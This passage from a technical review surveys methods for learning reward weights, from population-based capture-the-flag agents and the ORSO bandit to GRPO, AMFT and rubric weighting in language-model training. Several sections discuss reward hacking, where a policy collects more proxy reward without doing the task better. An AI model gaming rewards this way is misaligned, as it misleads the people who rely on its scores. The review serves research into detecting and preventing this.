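An outer level can work without derivatives by training several policies under different weights, measuring the true return of each and keeping the best. In the corridor, a designer might train one agent at each of five weights: 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The two largest weights make pacing the best strategy, and the smallest barely changes the policy, but an agent trained at 0.01 should learn to walk straight in. Finding that agent takes very little testing. If one policy succeeds in 90% of episodes and the others never succeed, testing each policy for three episodes will identify the successful one 99.9% of the time.

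Comparing finished policies measures a weight's full effect over training. In the key-and-door example, this includes every door the agent later learns to open because of the proxy, which a one-step meta-gradient misses. The method works with any kind of learner because the outer level never differentiates through it. A stuck run also does less harm, because if one agent is stuck pacing at a weight of 0.03, a second agent trained at 0.02 from the start can still show that the lower weight is better.

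The drawback is that this method needs many training runs. Trying five values of a single weight takes five times the training, and if the weight varies between states, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states. With five possible values in each of the corridor's ten cells, there are almost ten million combinations. Bayesian optimisation can handle somewhat more weights. It fits a model of how return depends on the weights and uses it to pick the next ones to try, and researchers have applied it to token-level rewards for language models. But comparing whole runs mainly suits problems with only a few weights.

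Using one run per weight also makes it hard to separate the effect of the weight from the effect of the random seed. A designer would need about 18 runs of each weight to tell one that works in 80% of training runs from one that works in 50%, with a 2.5% chance of getting the order wrong. This matters less if the designer wants only one good policy, because a policy that came from a lucky seed is still good.

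Most of the methods below compare policies during training and either train the better ones further or copy them. This avoids training every candidate to the end.

### Rewards that evolved in a population

The best-known example is *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. At the end of each 4,500-step match, an agent received a true reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The proxies were 13 game events, such as picking up the enemy flag, tagging an opponent or losing a flag to the other team. Each agent had its own reward for each event and trained its policy on those rewards.

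Thirty agents trained at the same time, playing with and against one another. At intervals, the algorithm took a pair of agents and estimated from their skill ratings how likely one was to beat the other. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the lower-rated agent copied the other's policy, its 13 rewards and its training settings. Each copied reward and setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. The agent then had to play 1,000 games before it could change again. That works out to about 1,400 policy updates, so a new reward had far longer to show its effect than a one-step meta-gradient allows.

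The true reward came only once per match, but nearly every result gave some evidence of which agent was stronger. The matchmaking favoured opponents of similar skill, so even a weak agent won some of its games. The training games also supplied the match results, so the outer level needed no separate evaluation.

Agents that trained on the match result alone learned nothing. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) plot the skill ratings over training in *Capture the Flag*, an account of the version published in *Science*. An agent that played against itself, with the game's standard points as its reward, peaked below strong human players. The agents with evolved rewards passed the level of those players after roughly 180,000 games, but they also had a population to train with and a memory that worked at two timescales.

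A test called fetch, which is capture the flag without opponents, separates these ingredients. None of the agents below had practised it.

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Playing itself, standard points | 9 |
| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards and two-timescale memory | 37 |

The evolved rewards account for the rise from 14 to 23. This is good evidence that they helped, although fetch measures navigation and teamwork more than the ability to win. It is less clear how much of the gain came from evolution itself, because the comparisons did not include a population that kept its random starting rewards. Those starting rewards may have helped on their own. They gave every event a non-zero reward, while the standard points give nothing for seven of the 13 events, and the designers had already chosen whether each event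 earned a bonus or a penalty.

The rule for changing rewards also limits what the search can correct. Raising or lowering a number by 20% never changes its sign, so a bonus that should have been a penalty could shrink but never become one. Reducing a reward tenfold takes 11 downward changes. Over 450,000 games, one line of agents could go through at most about 450 rounds of changes, in which each reward would change about 22 times. The hundredfold spread in the starting values, from 0.1 to 10, was therefore probably important.

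The rewards shifted sensibly during training. The population's reward for picking up the enemy flag was large early on and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. This fits a proxy that is useful at first and less useful later, a case the controlled experiments on misleading proxies left out. But this is only an observation, and a reward can also spread through a population because it happens to belong to an agent with a strong policy. Jaderberg and colleagues also list the greediness of the outer search as a limitation, since an agent whose reward would help only much later may lose its comparison first and be overwritten.

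### ORSO: candidate rewards as arms of a bandit

Dividing a fixed training budget between candidate rewards resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. In *ORSO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat each candidate as an arm with its own policy. At each turn, their algorithm picks a candidate, trains its policy a little further on that reward, and evaluates the policy on the true reward. At the end, it selects the policy with the highest true return. The candidates could be one proxy at several weights, but in the experiments they were reward programs written by GPT-4.

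Each turn of training changes a candidate's policy and so can change its return, unlike a slot machine, whose average payout is fixed. ORSO's preferred selection rule, which Zhang and colleagues take from Dann, Gentile and Pacchiano, is designed for this situation. It tracks regret, the gap between a policy's true return and that of an optimal policy, added up over turns. The rule assumes that candidate $i$ has accumulated regret of at most $d_i\sqrt{n_i}$ after $n_i$ turns, where $d_i$ is an estimated coefficient that starts at a small minimum. It always picks the candidate with the lowest $d_i\sqrt{n_i}$, which keeps these bounds roughly equal.

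After each turn, the rule checks whether the candidate it has just trained is doing worse than its coefficient allows:

$$\bar u_i+\frac{d_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K\ln n_i/\delta)}{n_i}}\;<\;\max_j\left(\bar u_j-c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K\ln n_j/\delta)}{n_j}}\right).$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the candidate's average true return over its turns, $K$ is the number of candidates, and the terms with $c$ are margins for noise, with $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. If the inequality holds, the candidate trails another by more than its allowance and noise together can explain, so the rule doubles $d_i$. Balancing the amounts makes a candidate's number of turns proportional to $1/d_i^2$, so each doubling cuts its turns to a quarter, relative to the others. A poor candidate soon gets few turns, but the rule never drops it.

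Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total regret of every candidate after $T$ turns is at most

$$6\,d_*\sqrt{n_*+1}+5c\sqrt{(n_*+1)\ln\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}},$$

where the star marks the best candidate and $d_*$ is its true coefficient. Since $d_*\sqrt{n_*}$ is normally the best candidate's own regret, no candidate wastes more than about six times what the best one loses while learning, plus an allowance for noise. The bound concerns how the budget is divided and doesn't imply that any candidate is good. If the best one levels off at half the attainable return, its regret keeps growing in proportion to its turns, and the bound grows with it.

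The proof assumes that one candidate has at least as much accumulated return as any other after the same number of turns, however many that is, and that its average return keeps rising. This is a strong assumption, because it rules out a proxy that brings quick early gains and then holds the agent back. Zhang and colleagues' own illustration of the selection problem also violates it, since one reward leads early and then levels off while another overtakes it. Dann and colleagues' original guarantee doesn't need the assumption, but it is weaker, and its bound grows with the square of the largest coefficient the best candidate has ever had.

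### What ORSO achieved in simulation

The tests used six tasks in Isaac Gym, a robot simulator: balancing a pole, balancing a ball, running with a four-legged ant or a humanoid, and turning an object with either of two robot hands. Each task had 27 runs, covering three budgets (enough to fully train 5, 10 or 15 policies), three numbers of candidates (4, 8 and 16) and three seeds. The main baseline was a uniform strategy that trains each candidate fully, whatever its results.

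At the largest budget, ORSO earned an average of 56% more task reward than the uniform strategy across tasks. With budgets of 10 or more, it also beat rewards that experts wrote by hand. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the uniform strategy needed up to eight graphics processors in parallel to reach the experts' level as quickly as ORSO did on one.

Part of the 56% may come from other differences between ORSO and the uniform baseline than how they divide the budget. Before training, ORSO discards reward programs that crash or return invalid numbers. The baseline did not, so some of its candidates were useless from the start. ORSO also wrote half of each new batch of candidates from scratch, while the baseline built only on its best reward so far. Comparisons of selection rules within ORSO show the effect of dividing the budget more clearly. Regret balancing did best on average, closely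 followed by Exp3, a rule that keeps exploring more widely. Even simple greedy rules did much better than the uniform strategy.

A larger test on the ant used fixed sets of 48 and 96 candidates and five seeds. Regret balancing consistently found an effective reward, whereas the greedier rules did not beat the expert reward on average. To check the choices, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on each of the 96 rewards. Average returns ranged from 0 to 10.24, and ORSO's choices included the best reward and others that scored 9.77 and 9.55. But good rewards were common in the set, with 16 of the 96 scoring above 9. A designer who spent the same budget fully training 15 candidates picked at random would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 16.

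The true rewards were also fairly informative. The balancing tasks gave a reward for every step without a failure, and the running tasks rewarded distance covered. Only the robot-hand tasks had sparse rewards, given for steps on which the object was close to the target angle. ORSO also needs a true reward that a program can calculate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that should walk with a "nice" gait, which is hard to write down as a reward. They suggest learning such a reward from people's preferences or getting it from a vision-language model. Either would make the outer objective a proxy too, and ORSO could not detect that proxy's errors.

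### When the early leader is the wrong choice

Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, show the danger of relying on early returns with a simple two-armed test. One arm gives an average reward of 0.5 from the start. The other starts at zero and improves by 0.01 each time the algorithm picks it, up to a ceiling. Over 1,000 episodes, a greedy rule still favored the constant arm when the ceiling was 0.75 or 0.95.

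A short calculation explains this. With a ceiling of 0.95, the improving arm becomes the better choice after 50 picks, but its average return, which includes the bad early episodes, takes about 100 picks to reach 0.5. A greedy rule that explores at random in 10% of episodes picks the improving arm in only 5% of all episodes, so it needs about 2,000 episodes to make those 100 picks.

Regret balancing can do better in the same task, depending on the minimum coefficient. Without noise, and with a minimum of 1, the improving arm's coefficient doubles once, the arm gets a fifth of the turns, and its average catches up after about 500 turns. With a minimum of 0.1, the coefficient doubles five times, and the arm ends up with only about one turn in 1,000. A designer who doesn't know how slowly a good reward might start has no obvious way to choose the minimum.

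### Deciding how far to trust advice

Satsangi and Behboudian's full method applies the same reasoning to a proxy reward that represents advice. The agent learns two sets of action values, one from the true reward and one from the advice. An earlier method, PIES, added the two sets together and reduced the weight on the advice from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. The right schedule depends on whether the advice is good, which the designer usually doesn't know. The new method decides at the start of each episode which set to follow. The advice never enters the values learned from the true reward, so following bad advice wastes episodes but doesn't change the agent's main objective.

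There are three versions:

- LPIES follows each set half the time until the average return from the advice falls below the other average, then drops the advice for good.
- RPIES also alternates, but drops the advice only when confidence intervals for the two future returns no longer overlap.
- UPIES favours the option with the higher optimistic forecast of future returns.

RPIES and UPIES forecast returns with small neural networks constrained to predict only increases, on the assumption that a learner improves with practice. In the two-armed test, UPIES favoured the better arm at all four ceilings. Without the constraint, its results were much less consistent.

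The experiment most relevant to misleading proxies used a 20×20 grid with a reward of 100 in the far corner. "Friendly" advice rewarded the agent for moving east, towards a nearer corner with a reward of only 5. Under the greedy rule, the agent kept following this advice because it brought a reward quickly. UPIES recovered the best policy almost as fast as an agent without advice, and RPIES did so more slowly. All three versions also learned faster with good advice and recovered from advice that pointed directly away from the goal. The tests on cartpole and the video game Pong used only good advice.

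The theory behind the forecasts is weaker than these results. It assumes that the return from one option doesn't depend on how often the agent follows the other. But advice is supposed to help by giving the main learner useful experience, which should affect that learner's return. RPIES also treats successive forecasts as independent samples, although each comes from mostly the same data as the last.

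LPIES would be risky with rare rewards. Suppose following the advice succeeds in 10% of episodes and ignoring it succeeds in 5%. In a third of runs, the first success comes from an episode without advice. The average for the advice is then still zero, so LPIES drops the advice permanently, even though following it succeeds twice as often.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, use a bandit to choose a different measure of trust, the parameter $\beta$. Their agent has a rough estimate $\tilde V(s)$ of the best return available from each state. $\beta$ is the largest factor by which this estimate might fall short, so the true value is never above $\beta\tilde V(s)$. The agent caps its own value estimates at this bound and scales its exploration bonus in the same way. It can therefore stop exploring a region once the cap shows that nothing there could beat the best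 known route.

Choosing $\beta$ too low is dangerous. If a state is really worth 0.9 and the estimate is 0.5, a $\beta$ of 1.5 caps the state at 0.75, and the agent may settle for an alternative worth 0.8. If $\beta$ is too high, the agent avoids this mistake but explores more than it needs to. For a given gap in value, the bound on visits to a poor action grows with $\beta^2$, so it is about 2.5 times as high at $\beta = 1.9$ as at $\beta = 1.2$.

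To avoid setting $\beta$ by hand, the agent can run several versions of the algorithm with different values and give more episodes to those with higher returns. In small mazes with a reward only at the goal, this did about as well as knowing the right value, but fell behind as the value estimates $\tilde V$ became less accurate. Rewards and movements were deterministic. The researchers made each $\tilde V$ by randomly rescaling the true values, so the estimates were imprecise but never put the goal in the wrong place. The result supports using sparse returns to choose a single trust parameter, but does not yet support using them to reject a misleading proxy.

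### How many evaluation episodes a comparison needs

Success rates of 90% and zero were easy to tell apart because the difference was so large. When two policies both succeed rarely, the sampling noise that causes sign errors in gradients can also make the worse policy look better. The table extends the earlier calculation for two actions to whole policies. One policy again succeeds twice as often as the other, and the chance of choosing wrongly is at most about 2.5%. In the last column, one candidate has the higher success rate and 15 have the lower one.

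| Success rates | Two candidates, episodes each | Sixteen candidates, episodes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 27 | 960 |
| 10% and 5% | 210 | 7,600 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 2,290 | 82,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 23,000 | 826,000 |

Whether this is practical depends on where the true reward comes from. Suppose an episode lasts one minute and the rates are 1% and 0.5%. One real robot would need 57 days of continuous operation to compare 16 candidates. A person who spent a minute judging each episode would need almost 1,400 hours. A simulator running 4,000 copies of the task at once would finish in 21 minutes, even if each copy ran in real time. ORSO's frequent evaluations are therefore practical mainly in simulation.

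A bandit can reduce the total by giving poor candidates fewer evaluations. ORSO also averages the evaluations from all of a candidate's turns, but these include evaluations of older and usually weaker versions of the policy. Cautious confidence intervals can also cancel the reduction. RPIES uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives equally wide intervals at every success rate for a given number of episodes. If the inequality were applied directly to observed success rates, separating the 95% intervals around 1% and 0.5% would take about 295,000 episodes per candidate, more than 100 times the figure in the table.

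Picking the highest score from many noisy ones also makes the winner look better than it is. If 16 policies each have a true success rate of 5% and each is tested on 20 episodes, there is a 72% chance that at least one will score 15% or higher. A designer can correct for this by retesting the leading candidates on new episodes, which requires more evaluation but no extra training.

Picking the worse of two policies that succeed 1% and 0.5% of the time may not matter much, since neither is close to solving the task. Telling a weight that works from one that traps the agent matters more, and it takes few test episodes once the policy trained with the working weight has trained long enough. Early in training, that policy may still succeed as rarely as the others, and if every test episode fails, the designer has no basis for choosing a weight.

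## Learned weights in language-model training

Language models that learn to solve hard problems face the same shortage of successes. The model is the policy, and it writes each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the usual algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, the advantage

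$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Every token in an answer gets the same credit. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that a group with no correct answer gives no useful signal.

Developers therefore add denser signals. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, a format reward encourages a properly laid-out answer, and a rubric lists criteria for another model to check. The model being trained can also imitate reference solutions. In open-ended conversation, human judgement is the scarce signal, and developers usually substitute a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses.

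According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), neural process reward models, which score individual steps, need expensive human labels and are particularly prone to reward hacking, in which the policy collects more proxy reward without doing the task better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used no process reward model, only a correctness reward and a weighted format reward.

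### A small weight can have a large effect

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a smaller weight may not shrink the update the way it did in the corridor. Suppose the training reward is $r+\lambda f$, where $f$ is 1 for a well-formatted answer and 0 otherwise. If the model writes eight wrong answers and four are well formatted, those four receive $\lambda$ and the others receive 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both $\lambda/2$. The advantages are then $+1$ and $-1$ whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.001, ignoring the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator.

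If one of the unformatted answers is correct and $\lambda=0.1$, the advantage of a well-formatted wrong answer drops from $+1$ to about $-0.24$. The proxy therefore has its full effect on the problems the model can't yet solve, where no reward for a correct answer counteracts it.

An outer level would also struggle here, because the advantages in an all-wrong group don't depend on $\lambda$. Such groups contribute nothing to the one-step meta-gradient, even if held-out problems show clearly that the format reward is harmful. Standardising the two rewards separately before adding them avoids this. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) adds a separately standardised step-level advantage to the outcome advantage for agents that operate a computer screen. A weight on the step-level advantage would then scale its contribution even in all-wrong groups.

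The cancellation may help explain a result in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies fixed weights under GRPO. Lowering the weight on an auxiliary reward delayed when that reward took over training but didn't prevent it. In the paper's theoretical model, the largest safe weight differs between prompts and approaches zero for some of them, so no single positive weight is safe for a mixture that includes those prompts. A single learned weight would have the same problem unless it fell to zero. The paper proposes gating the auxiliary reward instead of adding it.

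Changing the reward weights sometimes has little effect on the model. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave one of three quality scores three times the weight of the others. This failed to steer a Llama model towards the favoured quality and only partly steered a Qwen model. If changing the weight doesn't predictably change the policy, an outer level can do little to improve true return by adjusting the weight, however well it measures that return.

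### A schedule written after the fact

The best example of a proxy that helps early and misleads later comes from a paper that schedules the weight by hand instead of learning it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit video over many turns, with a reward for the finished edit and a weighted process reward for each turn. When the weight stayed fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model ended up worse than one trained only on outcomes in all but one type of task.

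The researchers then reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three task types, the average score was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. On the fourth, Fine Cut, the gain over the untrained model was 0.141, compared with 0.050. So the process reward helped for the first 20 or 30 updates and was harmful afterwards.

The researchers chose this schedule by hand after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, which takes a whole extra run. An outer level would have to detect the change during the first run, and the falling outcome reward suggests that the evidence was there. This case would be a good test for a learned weight.

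### AMFT: learning how much to imitate

He, Feng and Li (2025), in *AMFT*, do learn a weight during training, using a one-step meta-gradient. Their model minimises

$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is a reinforcement-learning loss based on correct answers and $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the loss for imitating reference solutions (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). The weight $\mu$ is on a training loss, not on a reward term. He and colleagues interpret imitation as the pursuit of an implicit reward, but the algorithm never adds that reward to the correctness reward. Raising $\mu$ also takes weight away from the true reward, which always has a weight of 1 in $r+zf$.

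The outer objective $U$ is accuracy on held-out problems. Differentiating through one plain gradient step gives

$$\frac{dU}{d\mu}\approx\alpha\,\nabla U(\theta')\cdot\big(\nabla L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)-\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)\big).$$

Training moves the model against the gradient of each loss, so $\mu$ rises if a step of imitation would improve held-out accuracy more than a step of reinforcement learning would. A second rule adjusts $\mu$ at every step according to the policy's entropy, compared with a target $H^*$ measured after a short imitation warm-up:

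$$\mu\leftarrow\text{clip}\Big(\mu+\eta_\mu\frac{dU}{d\mu}+\eta_H(H^*-H),\;0.05,\;0.95\Big).$$

According to the paper's text, high entropy should increase imitation under this second rule, but in the formula and pseudocode it reduces imitation.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. SRFT, the strongest competitor, sets its weights with a fixed formula based on entropy.

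| Training | Five maths benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| SRFT | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| AMFT | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| AMFT without the meta-gradient | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| AMFT without the entropy rule | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| AMFT without the warm-up | 56.2 | 58.8 |

AMFT also did best on a visual card game and a street-navigation task, using LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B. But removing the entropy rule hurt more than removing the meta-gradient in every test. With the meta-gradient alone, accuracy on the maths benchmarks was only 0.4 points higher than with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The tables show no spread over repeated runs, and the SRFT scores come from the SRFT paper.

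A more basic difficulty with crediting the meta-gradient is that it could move the weight by at most about 0.0025 over the whole run. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so moving $\mu$ from 0 to 1 for a single update can't change accuracy by more than 1. For one small update, accuracy is nearly linear in $\mu$, so the meta-gradient can't be much larger than 1 either. AMFT computes it every 20 steps, or 25 times in all, and multiplies it by $\eta_\mu=0.0001$.

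The plotted weight changes far more than that. In the card game, it stays near 0.9 for roughly the first 150 steps and then falls, although the listed starting value is 0.5. The entropy rule can't account for the high start. Its rate is 0.0005, so raising the weight by 0.4 would take 800 steps with an entropy gap of 1, and the gap is zero when the main training begins. The implementation may rescale the meta-gradient, but the published update doesn't include that step.

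The same problem affects the test of how often to compute the meta-gradient. Training with five meta-updates scored 59.3% on the maths benchmarks, compared with 57.0% with none. But under the published rule, five updates could have changed the weight by only about 0.0005. Until someone reproduces the runs, AMFT is weak evidence that a meta-gradient can set such a weight well.

He and colleagues rely on the small outer step size, the limits on $\mu$, the entropy rule and the gap between meta-updates to control noise. They suggest that a gap of 20 steps averages out some of the noise, but it only reduces the number of noisy updates, because the algorithm computes each meta-gradient from one validation batch and doesn't use the batches in between. The lower limit on $\mu$ also means that imitation keeps at least 5% of the weight even if the reference solutions are bad, a case they didn't test.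 They list dependence on a good validation set as one of the method's limitations.

The untrained maths model already answered 22.7% of the benchmark problems correctly, so true reward was not especially rare in these experiments. At a similar rate on training problems, eight answers to the same problem would usually include at least one correct answer.

### Dividing one reward among the tokens

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, put weights on rewards and set those weights by comparing training trials instead of differentiating. A reward model scores a whole response. Two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each token contributed to that score by hiding tokens and measuring how the score changes. The reward model's attention pattern provides a third estimate. The shaped reward divides the score among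 the tokens according to a weighted mixture of these three estimates and the original score.

Each of 25 trials trained the policy on 80 samples with one set of weights. The outer level then measured the average reward on validation prompts, and Bayesian optimisation used the results to pick the next weights. Training continued from the best checkpoint so far, so a later set of weights could score higher partly because the model had trained longer.

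The method took its validation reward from the same reward model whose score it was dividing up. If that model overrates long responses, weights that produce longer responses will score higher at both levels. Koo and colleagues used a separate judge, GPT-4 Turbo, only for the final evaluation. The two measures sometimes disagreed. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the mixture of SHAP and attention had the second-highest reward-model score of the ten reinforcement-learning variants, but the lowest win rate with the judge, 51.1%. The mixture of SHAP and LIME came first on both measures, with a win rate of 64.8%, compared with 57.6% for the undivided reward.

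Using all the estimates together did worse than using only SHAP and LIME, although the optimiser could have set the extra weight to zero. Koo and colleagues attribute this to too few trials for the larger search. So 25 short trials may not be enough to lower the weight on an unhelpful estimate, even with just four weights.

The experiment also couldn't include a misleading proxy in the sense used so far. The token shares and the weights each add up to one, so a response earns the same total reward however the method divides it among its tokens. As with potential-based shaping, the weights can affect how fast the policy learns but not which policy is best.

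*MetaOPD* also learns token weights, but on the loss for matching a teacher model's predictions. Its outer signal is how well the student predicts reference solutions from the training set after a trial update. This signal is separate from the teacher and much denser than one based on correct final answers, though a model can solve a problem without reproducing the reference solution. Averaged over eight answers per problem, the learned weights beat uniform ones by 1.99 percentage points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 2.25 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Random weights did about as well as uniform ones on validation loss, so simply varying the weights was not enough.

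However, the method keeps the average token weight in each response at 1, and no weight can fall below about 0.6. It can shift emphasis between tokens, but it can't reduce the teacher's overall influence on a response, even if the teacher is wrong throughout.

### Learning the reward model itself

Zeng and colleagues tested their Hessian-free algorithm by fine-tuning a small language model to write happy tweets. The outer level learned a whole reward model rather than a weight on an existing reward. It trained the reward model to predict which of two tweets from the current policy people would prefer. A rule-based sentiment scorer stood in for people and always chose the more positive tweet. The language model and the reward model were both four-layer transformers.

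The algorithm produced more positive tweets than standard training, which fits a reward model to samples from the original model and then freezes it. It also beat a simpler method that alternates between the two levels but ignores how the reward model affects the policy. The entropy bonus was zero throughout, although the convergence theorems assume a positive one at every step.

The sentiment scorer is independent of the learned reward, so the outer signal is better in this respect than Koo and colleagues'. But the scorer never made a mistake and could label every pair, so the signal was neither noisy nor scarce. The reward model also had no planted fault at the start for the outer level to correct.

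### Weights among several rewards

Rubrics are the most natural setting for learned reward weights because each criterion is a separate proxy. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a prompted language model writes the criteria, which range from essential facts to optional matters of style, and sets their weights without learning them from results.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses a rubric to score coding agents partway through long tasks. It chooses the rubric's weights so that the weighted score ranks stored attempts in the same order as their final outcomes. The method adds noise to the criterion scores during fitting so the weights don't depend on small grading errors. The final outcome is separate from the rubric, and a criterion can receive a weight of zero.

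Weights fitted this way measure how well a criterion predicts success, which isn't the same as whether rewarding it leads to success. In stored attempts, running the tests may correlate with fixing the bug, but results from the 14-billion-parameter coding model show that rewarding test runs need not produce fixes. Refitting the weights on new attempts could reveal this problem, provided some of those attempts still succeed.

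*MetaRubric* (2026) moves weight towards criteria that the policy still fails. It finds these failures in a separate grading pass rather than from the training scores, but that pass applies the same rubric, so the method will tend to raise the weight of a mistaken criterion if good answers keep failing it. The method pools similar criteria because errors on a single one are too sparse, and it limits how far the weights can move from the rubric's original priorities.

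*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a statistical model from educational testing. A network predicts each criterion's difficulty and how well it separates good answers from bad, and the method infers an answer's quality from the whole pattern of passes and failures. With a Qwen model as the policy, the method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO with fixed rubric points. It assumes that all the criteria indicate the same underlying quality, and a misleading criterion would violate that assumption.

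Other methods balance broader objectives. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses gradients to estimate how much learning each objective improves the model overall, then gives more weight to the objectives that help most. This produced better trade-offs than fixed weights, but among objectives that the designer already wanted. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its own adaptive weights correct an imbalance between rewards but do not validate the rewards themselves. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes a wider range of methods whose weights respond to the prompt, the state of training or conflicts between objectives. None of these methods checks its weights against an independent result.

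| Work | What the weights multiply | Outer signal | Separate from what is weighted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Imitation and reinforcement-learning losses | Correct answers on held-out problems | From imitation, yes; the other loss uses the same kind of reward |
| *MetaOPD* | Loss on each token | Fit to reference solutions | Yes |
| Koo and colleagues | Ways of dividing a reward | Same reward model | No |
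| *Before the Rollout Ends* | Rubric criteria | Final outcomes of stored attempts | Yes |
| *MetaRubric* | Groups of rubric criteria | Second grading with the same rubric | No |

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no language-model experiment in which researchers deliberately included a faulty reward among several and tracked whether its learned weight fell. The simulated-control experiments with BiPaRS and BARFI remain the closest tests.

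### Which outer signal counts as true

Correct final answers are the best outer signal in these experiments, because a policy can't raise its score on them just by scoring higher with a step-level grader. But they are still an incomplete signal. As with the robots' torque penalty, an outer level that scores only correctness can drop a reward for clear reasoning, even if people have to read that reasoning.

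Measured accuracy can also be noisy. If one model is 61% accurate and another is 60% accurate, each must give about 18,400 independent answers to reduce the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to 2.5%. Testing both models on the same problems can reduce the number of answers needed.

A gain on held-out problems also doesn't prove that a reward contains useful information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies why language models can improve when their rewards are random, and finds that the effect depends on the starting model and the input. Such a gain could cause an outer level to raise the weight on a worthless reward. Training a second model on random rewards, with the same starting point and weight, would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on the reward's content.

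Systematically wrong rewards can be just as hard to detect. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong. Llama models tended to earn high training rewards but generalise worse. Neither group was trained with a learned weight that could adjust to the wrong rewards.

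A method may not recover the right weight even when its outer signal is correct. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) learned weights on two sources of training text for GPT-2, a small language model, in tasks where the researchers knew the right mixture. In a multilingual task, the method could favour a solution that had better validation behaviour but weights further from the right mixture.

The corrupted answers would make a suitable planted proxy. A researcher could combine a sparse reward for correct answers with a proxy reward for matching the corrupted ones, learn the proxy's weight from clean held-out problems, and run the experiment on both Qwen and Llama models. With Llama, falling held-out accuracy should cause the outer level to lower the weight. With Qwen, the weight could stay high even though the proxy reward is almost always wrong, because training on it may still improve held-out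 accuracy.
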